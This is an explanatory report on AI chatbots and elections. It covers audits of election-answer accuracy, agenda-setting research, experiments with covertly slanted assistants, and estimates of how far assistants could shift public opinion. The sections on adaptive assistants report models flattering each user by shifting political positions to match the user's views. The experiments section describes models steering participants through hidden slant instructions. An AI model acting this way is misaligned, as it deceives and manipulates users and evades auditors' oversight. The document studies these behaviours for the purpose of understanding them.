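In the main trial, nobody told the assistants to persuade. A separate trial with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. These instructions did not measurably change what people learned. This result may not contradict the British persuasion experiments described earlier, in which GPT-4o moved opinions by more than 8 points. The instructed model argued for each side about equally often, so its effects on belief in true and false statements could have cancelled out on average. The participants' research task may also have kept the conversations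 on facts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The trial supports this for established issues, but it used short research sessions in one country, measured beliefs immediately afterwards, and left out models known for strong political bias. It also tested older assistants, most of which could not search the web. Today's assistants can look up recent events, but they can also pick up falsehoods from the web.

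### Compared with what?

An assistant that makes errors can still leave people better informed if they would otherwise have been wrong more often. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters would correctly guess a rule about mail ballots, and an assistant gets it right 88% of the time. If everyone follows the assistant, 88 voters end up with the right answer. About 35 who would have guessed wrong are now right, and about 7 who would have guessed right are now wrong. An audit of the assistant's answers would measure the 12% error rate but not the increase in correctly informed voters.

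More generally, if a share t of users adopts the assistant's answer, the share who are right changes by

t × (a − b)

where a is the assistant's accuracy and b is the share who would have been right without it. This assumes that the assistant is equally likely to be wrong whatever the user already believes. If 95% of the same voters would have found the correct rule on their state's website, the assistant leaves 7 more voters out of 100 with the wrong answer. Its accuracy is 88% in both cases, but it helps people who would have guessed and harms people who would have checked.

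Counting right answers also doesn't separate people who don't know from people who are wrong. Someone who realizes she doesn't know a voting deadline may call the election office, but someone who is confident in the wrong date has no reason to.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a rare audit that compared chatbots with a realistic alternative, ordinary search. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left a story entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results failed to challenge stories more often than the ordinary links did.

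The scoring was generous to the search engines, since a page of results passed if it had even one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood. A user might have clicked on a different link. The chatbots still did better, but with only 30 questions the size of their lead is uncertain. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, but they resemble what someone might ask after hearing a rumour. For that person, the alternative to the chatbot is often a page of search results, or believing the rumour.

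Assistants can also inform voters better than good sources that are hard to use. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters a chatbot and others the traditional voter guide to ballot measures. On questions that required reading further into the guide, chatbot users were 18% more accurate and took 10% less time. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used an AI guide built on data from the election site Ballotpedia chose candidates closer to their own policy views than people who used their preferred sources. That guide drew on vetted information, which a general assistant may not find.

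### Where the comparison turns against assistants

Breaking news is harder for assistants than the settled issues in the British trial. In Forum AI's test, 44% of answers about breaking news had factual errors, compared with 26% for questions whose answers seldom change, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. One of the hardest of the broadcasters' questions was about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers to it, compared with 9% for the question of how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The German broadcaster DW found that an assistant still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

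Good sources are also scarce in the first hours of a story. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are few and doubtful ones plentiful. The same shortage affects ordinary search, so assistants may do no worse than search in these cases, but users of either can end up misinformed.

For local voting rules, people have a much better source than an assistant, because the office that sets a deadline usually publishes it. An assistant can help by sending people there, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in only 39.4% of its answers in the States United test. Asking a second assistant may not help, because different assistants often make the same mistake. All six models in ISD's test answered, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just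 because the date on its envelope was missing or incorrect, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A lack of sources is a better warning sign, since only about a third of the answers that cited none were complete.

Assistants are also less reliable in some languages other than English. The share of accurate and complete answers in ISD's test fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and the share of outdated or inaccurate ones rose from 12% to 18%. When asked whether people could vote by mail, assistants gave accurate and complete answers 77% of the time in English but only 42% of the time in Spanish. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, found that the ten leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, counting both false claims and refusals to answer.

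Neither audit compared the assistants with what speakers of these languages would otherwise have read. A Spanish speaker whose county publishes its voting rules only in English might still be better off with an assistant that is right most of the time. A Russian speaker whose search results come mostly from state media might also benefit, unless the assistant relies on the same sites.

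## Can assistants set the agenda or shift opinion by framing?

An assistant that makes no factual errors can still influence its users through the subjects it raises and the way it describes them. Research shows that news outlets change what people worry about and discuss by choosing which true stories to run. Assistants have fewer chances to do this because their users normally pick the subject, but they have more scope for framing. In experiments, models that researchers had slanted to the left or right changed people's opinions and spending choices, even when the slant went against their own party.

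### How news coverage sets the agenda

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 registered but undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians said. They compared the answers with the coverage in the media those voters used. The issues with the most coverage were also the ones voters considered most important. Most later comparisons of this kind have found correlations of 0.5 or higher.

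These correlations can't establish whether news coverage shapes public concern or follows it. Editors may cover what their readers already worry about, and a riot or a jump in prices can worry editors and readers at the same time. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, wrote that the research inspired by Chapel Hill had produced considerable confusion, partly over the direction of cause and effect.

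In experiments that Iyengar and Kinder describe in *News That Matters*, researchers changed the order and emphasis of stories in television newscasts without making the changes obvious. Iyengar and colleagues found that viewers came to see the prominent problems as more important. Viewers also gave those problems more weight when they judged the president, an effect called priming. Suppose a viewer gives the president 3 out of 10 for defence and 8 for the economy. If she weighs the two equally, her overall rating is 5.5. If a week of stories about defence raises its weight to 70%, her rating falls to 4.5, although her opinion of his record on each issue hasn't changed.

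*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports a similar test on real news, using 48 mostly small American outlets. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets wrote about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would appear in. The articles led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the policy area over the week. The paper reports this as a 62.7% increase, but that figure compares a week of extra posts with one ordinary day's total. Compared with a whole week's posts, the increase was 10.4%.

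New people joined the discussion, and 3,287 more people than usual posted on the first day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the view in the articles. Some people may have changed their minds, or people who already agreed may have become more willing to say so. The researchers chose weeks when they expected little other news, and Twitter posts are only a rough guide to what the wider public cares about.

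None of these effects required a false statement. A later study suggests that falsehoods mainly affect what people believe the facts are. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a very large German news site, to run four experiments, each with more than 3,000 participants. They randomly showed people true or false stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Whether a story was true or false had a large effect on readers' factual beliefs but almost none on their political attitudes or the policies they wanted, at least in the short term. This is one of the few studies to vary accuracy while keeping the outlet the same. It did not test whether the stories made people think an issue was more important.

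Inaccurate outlets can also influence which subjects other outlets cover. *The agenda-setting power of fake news* (Vargo, Guo and Amazeen, 2018) compared the topics covered by fake news sites, fact-checkers and other online media from 2014 to 2016, and concluded that fake news sites did not have excessive power. Fake news sites and partisan media influenced each other's topics, and partisan media seemed especially susceptible in 2016. The influence of fake news on the media as a whole was small and declined over the three years, according to CU Boulder's *Fake news outlets have more media impact than fact-checking outlets* (2017). Stories about other countries were the most affected, perhaps because journalists find it harder to observe events there firsthand.

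The researchers could not tell whether other outlets were repeating the false stories or refuting them, as Amazeen explains in Boston University's *Fake News Influences Real News*. The difference may not matter much for agenda-setting, because a newspaper that spends a week debunking a rumour about a candidate's health still draws attention to her health.

### Who chooses the subject?

An assistant has less opportunity than a newspaper editor to set the agenda, because it answers the question the user asked. An editor can put crime on the front page, where even readers who bought the paper for the football will see it.

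Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined what people ask about in 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025. Language models classified the users' messages, and Zu checked a sample against human judgments. Only 3.9% of conversations contained any politics, even under a broad definition that included questions about government benefits and complaints to public agencies. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the model to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Users argued or gave an opinion in 9.4%.

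These figures are approximate. In the sample, human coders disagreed with the model's label for about 23% of the messages it had labelled political, and they agreed with it on the user's purpose only 64% of the time. The conversations are also not representative. Political content appeared in 3.3% of those from free public ChatGPT services, but in 18.7% of those that people had chosen to share through a link.

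Users' interest in politics also depends partly on events. After the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election, Americans' political conversations with AI became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while conversations elsewhere showed no comparable change. In cases like this, the news has probably set the agenda before users open an assistant.

But most people who ask assistants about politics want information, and although they choose the subject, they rarely choose what the answer contains. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked people to learn about an unfamiliar political topic from a chatbot. In 80.7% of cases, people first asked what the topic was, and many then asked for its pros and cons. The model's output determined which pros and cons they saw, how many of each, and which came first. An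 answer can also leave out options. In the States United test described earlier, ChatGPT usually omitted at least one declared candidate for governor. The links in an answer also influence which outlets a user reads next.

Sometimes the assistant even chooses the subject. A user who asks for a summary of the day's news gets a selection of stories, much like a front page. If millions of people get similar summaries, the selection could affect which issues they consider important, though it may largely repeat the choices of the outlets it draws on. Suggested follow-up questions can also steer a conversation. After an answer about a tax cut, one user might see "How will this affect the deficit?" and another "How much will my family save?", and they could come away with different ideas of what the tax cut is about.

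Assistants could plausibly set the agenda through news summaries and suggested questions. But the experiments on slanted assistants measured opinions about subjects the researchers had chosen, so they don't show whether a summary or suggested question changes which issues users care about.

### Experiments with slanted assistants

Fisher and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Hidden instructions set the political leaning of the liberal and conservative versions, including on the topics under discussion. Participants did not know that their chatbot might be biased. They had to send it at least three messages and sent five on average.

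In the first task, participants rated their support for little-known policies before and after the conversation. One policy, which conservatives tend to favour, was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In five of eight comparisons with the neutral version, people moved towards the model's side. When Democrats discussed a conservative policy with the conservative model, their odds of a more favourable shift were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who discussed such a policy with the liberal model became less supportive of it.

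The liberal model had no additional effect on policies that liberals favour, such as multifamily housing. Fisher and colleagues think this is because the neutral model had already moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on them. An assistant with no assigned slant may therefore change opinions just by explaining something unfamiliar.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four areas. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. The table shows how people whose model leaned against their party changed their budgets between the first and final versions, in percentage points of the budget. An asterisk marks a change that differed significantly from the change among users of the neutral model.

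| Spending area | Democrats with conservative model (95% interval) | Republicans with liberal model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4)* | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4)* |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9)* |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0)* | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

Each group moved about 8% of the budget towards the other party's usual priorities. These are large changes for a short conversation, but nobody was strongly attached to an imaginary city's budget, and 48% of participants asked for the model's opinion. The researchers measured the effects immediately and did not test whether they lasted.

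To see how the slant worked, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. The three versions used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but framed the choice differently. The conservative model talked more about security and safety, and the liberal model more about fairness and the economy. This suggests that framing accounted for much of the slant's effect. But both models also had instructions to favour one side, and the analysis didn't check whether their claims were accurate, so it can't separate the effect of framing from the effects of the choice of facts or of errors.

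Noticing the bias did not clearly protect people from it. About 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and their opinions and budgets shifted about as much as those of people who did not. However, the groups were small, and people who spot a bias may differ from others in ways that also affect how easily they change their minds. Advance warnings of hostile bias reduced persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, perhaps because people resist more when they expect hostility than when they notice a slant partway through. Democrats who said they knew more than most people about AI moved less on one type of topic, but this was a correlation and the evidence elsewhere was weak.

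### Can framing work alone?

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing. They asked 336 Americans how much the United States should spend on defence, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. All three were meant to give the same accurate budget information. One framed it to favour lower spending, another framed it to favour higher spending, and the third was supposed to be balanced.

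Average support fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured cuts, rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured higher spending and fell by 0.25 with the balanced one. The chatbot that favoured higher spending therefore raised support by 0.43 points relative to the balanced one, or about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot that favoured cuts did not differ significantly from the balanced one.

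Wise and colleagues' design does not quite support their conclusion that framing alone can influence people. They instructed both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user, although the chatbots sounded neutral. The two chatbots also made different arguments, with one suggesting moving money to schools and health care and the other linking a strong military to economic stability. Another 178 people dropped out or did not complete the required six exchanges, and those who stayed may have been more willing to listen.

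The study also reports a backfire effect, in which people whose values clashed with the chatbot's framing became more committed to their original view. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers count 32 of the 62 liberals who talked with the pro-spending chatbot as backfire cases, but those 32 didn't change their spending preference. Only 11% of the 62 lowered their preferred spending, compared with 13% of liberals who talked with the balanced chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted more spending after hearing the case for cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after a balanced conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

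Slant can also enter through writing tools that suggest how to finish a sentence. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues describe the results of such experiments as mixed, since some found an influence and others did not. These tools could matter because users end up putting the slant into their own words and because, going by Zu's figures, roughly one in eight political requests is for help with writing. But someone drafting a letter to her council usually knows what she wants it to say, so less of the content is left to the tool.

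### Assistants that adapt to the user

In the experiments above, the researchers fixed each model's slant, but an ordinary assistant's slant can depend on who is asking and how they phrase the question. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested this on ten models, using questions about ten contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, the models' answers differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the wording implied.

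When models chose answers from a list, changing the terms reversed which side they supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed commercial ones. When models wrote their own answers, as they do in ordinary use, the rates were 9.8% and 1.2%. The 9.8% figure depends on which AI judge scored the answers, and ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%.

Questions with a built-in assumption had a larger effect. Answers differed by an average of 1.14 points between paired versions of a question, such as one that mentioned the pressure immigration puts on public services and one that mentioned its contribution to economic growth. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a good answer should address the point the user raises. But a worried user and a hopeful one can still receive different accounts of the same policy.

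The researchers also told the models about the user. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. The experiment did not test how the answers affected real users.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. A simulated user chatted about an issue and gradually revealed a randomly assigned view, since people don't usually announce their ideology to a chatbot. The user then asked for the system's own position and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (it should always be illegal) to 10 (it should always be legal). Answers that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as refusals.

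| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Average score when answering strong liberals | Average score when answering strong conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.05 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | – |

The sixth system, Claude Opus 4.8, took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Its answers were moderate on average. For all the systems except GPT-5.5, the scores are based on a minority of conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

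The systems adapted much less on questions with a settled answer. Five of the six kept the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism, while Grok adjusted its answers on climate change to suit sceptics. All six moved towards the user's taste when the subject was pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics reflects developers' choices, since every system was able to adapt. Grok also adapted across subjects, adjusting its answers about gun control to what the user had said about abortion.

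### One slant for everyone, or agreement with each user

A uniform slant and agreement with the user would affect public opinion differently. As a simple model, suppose a conversation moves a person's opinion x a fraction k of the way towards the position m that the assistant expresses:

new opinion = x + k(m − x)

If the assistant gives everyone the same m, average opinion moves by k times the distance between m and the old average. If m depends on the user, movements in opposite directions can cancel out. The table applies the formula to two equal groups on Timoneda's abortion scale, with strong liberals at 9, strong conservatives at 1, and k set to 0.1. The group positions and k are hypothetical, but the last row uses GPT-5.5's average answer to each group.

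| What the assistant expresses | Liberals afterwards | Conservatives afterwards | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no conversation) | 9.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 to everyone | 8.80 | 1.60 | 5.20 | 7.20 |
| 10 to liberals, 0 to conservatives | 9.10 | 0.90 | 5.00 | 8.20 |
| 8.40 to liberals, 4.82 to conservatives | 8.94 | 1.38 | 5.16 | 7.56 |

A uniform slant shifts average opinion and brings the groups slightly closer together, while an assistant that gives each side a more extreme version of its own view drives them apart without changing the average. An assistant can also adapt to its users and still have an overall slant. GPT-5.5 adapted a great deal, but its answers moved only halfway toward conservatives' views, so in this model it shifts average opinion almost as far as an assistant that tells everyone 7.

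The model leaves out confidence, which agreement could increase even when nobody's position changes. By the Bayesian formula from earlier, someone who is 80% sure of a claim and thinks an assistant is right 70% of the time should become 90% sure when it agrees. Someone who gives the claim a 20% chance should drop to about 10% when the assistant rejects it. The average stays at 50%, but both people are more certain. If the assistant would have agreed with them whatever they believed, its answer was not evidence, and they would be right to ignore it. But a user who sees only her own conversation can't easily tell whether the assistant would have done so.

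Some evidence suggests that a like-minded model can push people further in the direction they already lean. In the budget task, the conservative model significantly changed all four areas of Republicans' budgets compared with the neutral model, and the liberal model did the same for Democrats. On the unfamiliar policies, a like-minded model had a clear effect in only two of four comparisons, partly because some people already agreed and had little room to move. The experiment did not cover months of use, when hardening of views would matter most.

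Outsiders also find it harder to detect when an assistant agrees with each user. A newspaper prints one text for all its readers, so critics can read it and complain. Auditors who question an assistant as an anonymous user see only the answer meant for that user, and if they average across users, opposite answers cancel out. For example, when Timoneda compared two versions of Grok, the older one accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion and the newer one accommodated only conservatives, yet Grok's average position barely changed.

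## How far could assistants shift public opinion?

Nobody has measured what AI assistants do to the opinion of a whole country, but multiplying four quantities gives a rough estimate:

net shift = share of the public reached × average effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts × net direction

The result is in points on a 0–100 agreement scale, averaged over everyone, including people who never ask an assistant about politics. Net direction is 1 if all the answers move opinion the same way and 0 if their effects cancel out. If 65% of the total effect favours one side and 35% the other, net direction is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3.

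Under plausible assumptions about current use, the net shift in public opinion is a few hundredths of a point. It could exceed one point if nearly half the public regularly consulted assistants that all leaned the same way.

### How many people ask?

In mid-October 2026, 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is roughly 21 million people. Most of them wanted to know candidates' positions or to check something they had heard. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 40% of these users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

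Broader questions produce higher figures. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that up to 44% do so at least occasionally. The British figure of 13% of eligible voters lies between the extremes, so this section uses it as the middle value in a range of 8% to 44%.

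These figures leave out people who see AI answers without looking for them. In the caucusai poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often puts an AI summary above its links. But glancing at a summary is a much weaker exposure than having a conversation, and nobody knows how many political searches produce a summary.

### How far does an answer move people?

In the British experiments, models prompted to persuade moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, newer models from 2025 and 2026 moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8 for elite competitive debaters who had prepared in advance.

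Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with short campaign-style videos. In August 2025, chatbot conversations raised the share of people who supported in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and a video raised it by 13.5. Conversations raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points and a video raised it by 5.9, though the video figure came from an earlier experiment and was adjusted to match the new participants. These figures are changes in the share of people who ended up on the model's side, so they can't replace the 9.4 points in the formula. The study also found no overall advantage in telling models to use facts and evidence. That instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive but clearly made GPT less so, which makes the link between information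 and persuasion less general than the British results suggested.

All of these models were instructed to persuade, and there is much less evidence on ordinary answers. When Wise and colleagues had people discuss defence spending with a chatbot meant to be balanced, support for spending fell by the equivalent of 3.6 points out of 100. The study had no control group, so some of the drop may have happened anyway. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, researching an issue moved people in a progressive direction, but by about the same amount whether they used an assistant or a search engine. If people would otherwise have searched, the assistant's additional effect on their opinions could be close to zero.

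An assumed effect of 2 points, with a range of 0 to 4, is consistent with both results. This is a guess, and a strongly slanted assistant could have a larger effect.

### How much of the effect lasts?

About 40% of the effect remained after a month in the British experiments. The earlier study by Chen and colleagues found a similar figure in its main example, where support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. Averaged across three related questions, 57% of the effect remained.

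Much less of the effect remains after longer periods. The study that tested models against debaters followed up with 2,782 participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Repeated use could offset the fading. Suppose someone has one political conversation a month, each pushes her the same way by the same amount, and 40% of any effect survives from one month to the next. The total shift in her opinion eventually ranges from 0.67 times the effect of a single conversation, just before each new one, to 1.67 times, just after. A lasting share of about 1 is therefore reasonable for regular users. This assumes that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first, which is probably too generous, since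 people run out of new arguments to hear. Experiments on partisan news have been too small to show how the effects of repeated exposure add up.

### Seven scenarios

The table combines these values. The first row uses the effect of a model told to persuade and assumes that every political user talked to one.

| Scenario | Reach | Effect (points) | Share lasting | Net direction | Net shift (points) |
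|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user meets a persuader, all on one side | 13% | 9.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary answers, all leaning one way | 13% | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary answers, partly cancelling | 13% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| The same, with American midterm reach | 8% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Factual errors only, all favouring one side | 13% | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Much wider use, one shared slant | 44% | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |
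| The same, renewed by regular use | 44% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.76 |

The first row is an upper limit only if each person has one conversation and use stays at 2024 levels. With the newer models' effect of 12.9 points, the estimate would be 0.67 points after a month but only about 0.25 after ten months. The first row is far too high for ordinary assistants, because hardly anyone's assistant is trying to change their views. Lowering the effect from 9.4 points to 2, with everything else unchanged, cuts the estimate by almost four fifths.

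The row for factual errors combines two earlier findings. Forum AI found an error in about 36% of election answers, and in the British conversations each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points of persuasion. If false claims persuade as much as true ones, errors add 0.36 × 0.30, or about 0.11 points, to the average answer's effect. Even ten such answers per user would shift national opinion by less than 0.06 points, and only if every error helped the same side. Wrong dates and misattributed quotations mostly help neither side. The 0.30 is the weak part of this estimate because it averages over all kinds of claims. A false report that a candidate had taken bribes could shift opinion far more than a wrong unemployment figure.

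Errors about voting procedures can stop someone from voting without changing her mind. In Pew's October survey, 40% of the people who used chatbots for election information, or 3.2% of all adults, asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could have misled them, the rate in the Dewey Square Group's test, about one adult in 500 received such an answer. Many of them would have found the right information in time, and the rest would have included supporters of both parties, so the effect on who wins should be even smaller.

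### Points are not votes

A net shift of 0.49 points does not mean that 0.49% of voters changed sides. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a shift in opinion is a poor guide to what people will do.

For votes, it is better to start from an experiment that asked about them. The one on Trump and Harris found voting intentions 3.1 percentage points apart after conversations with opposing models, or about 1.5 points per model. With a reach of 8%, a lasting share of 0.4 and every model on the same side, the shift is

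0.08 × 1.5 × 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.05 percentage points

This is still an upper estimate for a presidential race, because it assumes models that campaign for a candidate.

Opinions are easier to move in contests that voters know little about. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). One of them, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When voters use a chatbot while filling out their ballots, the effect has no time to fade, so the lasting share is close to 1. In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs, models arguing opposite sides left people without extreme views 22.7 points apart, or about 11 points per model. If every assistant argued for the same side of a ballot measure, the shift would be 8% of 11, or 0.9 points.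 At the 2 to 4 points assumed for ordinary answers, the shift would be 0.2 to 0.3 points.

### Compared with Fox News

Estimates of Fox News's effect on the Republican vote in the 2000 election range from about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. The corresponding figure for assistants is the 0.05 points above, which is between a sixth and a fourteenth as large. The first row of the table is close to the Fox News estimates, but it doesn't measure votes.

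The comparison is imperfect even in the same units. The Fox studies measured real towns after the same people had been able to watch every evening for years, so their results include the effects of repetition, conversations between neighbours and any change in which issues voters cared about. The estimate for assistants leaves out these effects because it only multiplies the effect from a survey experiment by a usage figure. Fox also had a consistent slant, whereas the estimate for assistants assumes one by setting net direction to 1, a value chosen to produce a high number.

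Dividing by the number of people reached should make assistants and Fox more comparable. The persuasion rate for assistants is about 1.2% if half of the users already supported the candidate, while DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated 3 to 8% for Fox. But persuasion rates are very sensitive to how researchers count exposure. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and campaign donations, the same change in donations implies a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric could have reached everybody and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of the population. The Fox estimates also vary with the method. A later team measured viewing differently and estimated 58% for the same election that DellaVigna and Kaplan studied.

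### Could a campaign get voters to talk to its chatbot?

A campaign could try to bring about the first scenario by building its own persuasive AI, but it would have to find people willing to talk to it. Chen and colleagues tested how hard that is.

The first two experiments compared persuasiveness among people who had already agreed to take part. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher describing his undocumented students. The second, with 5,267 people, used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Chatbots and advertisements won over equal shares of people, but the advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

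The researchers then spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations. When they offered people $1 to chat, 8,253 people saw the advertisement, but fewer than one in a hundred of them (73) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. Third, the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

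Each conversation cost $3.68 with the unpaid advertisement, $2.64 with the paid one and $2.39 on Prolific, including the cost of running the model. Chen and colleagues assumed that each conversation had the same lasting effect as in their first experiment, 5 percentage points. On that assumption, persuading one voter costs $74, $53 and $48 respectively, compared with their estimate of $100 for an ordinary YouTube advertisement.

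These figures suggest that chatbots are cheaper, but the comparison reduces only the advertisements' effect to reflect real-life conditions. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect in real life, because viewers in the experiment had to pay attention. This was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, and the median was 14%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, although they found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. With the median estimate, persuading a voter with advertisements costs about $7. Applying the same 14% to chatbots raises their cost per persuaded voter to between $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and defend the 1% figure by noting that campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate them.

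The larger problem is reaching enough people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield 5,500 persuaded voters. Showing the Meta advertisement to half of American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. If only one person in 113 accepts the invitation to chat, a chatbot would have to be 113 times as persuasive as a video advertisement that everyone watches in order to change as many minds. The newer models in the 2026 study were 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the videos. David Rand, who worked on several of the main persuasion experiments, also told AIhub that engagement is a high bar.

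Voters also dislike the idea of campaigns contacting them through chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the contact came from a person or a chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade. In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own views. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Attempts to persuade drew similar objections, whether they came from a person or a chatbot.

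The exception was willingness to take part, the outcome most relevant to reach, which did not consistently drop when the campaigner was a chatbot. Nobody in the study received a message, so willingness could be higher or lower with real invitations. If the dislike carries over, then for each voter it converted, a campaign would lose some trust among the many others it contacted, and the cost-per-vote figures don't include that loss.

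An assistant's provider has neither problem, because its users start the conversation.

### What could raise the estimate

A few companies supply nearly all the assistants people use. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, 44% of American adults have used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI. About half of adults use any chatbot, so most chatbot users have used ChatGPT.

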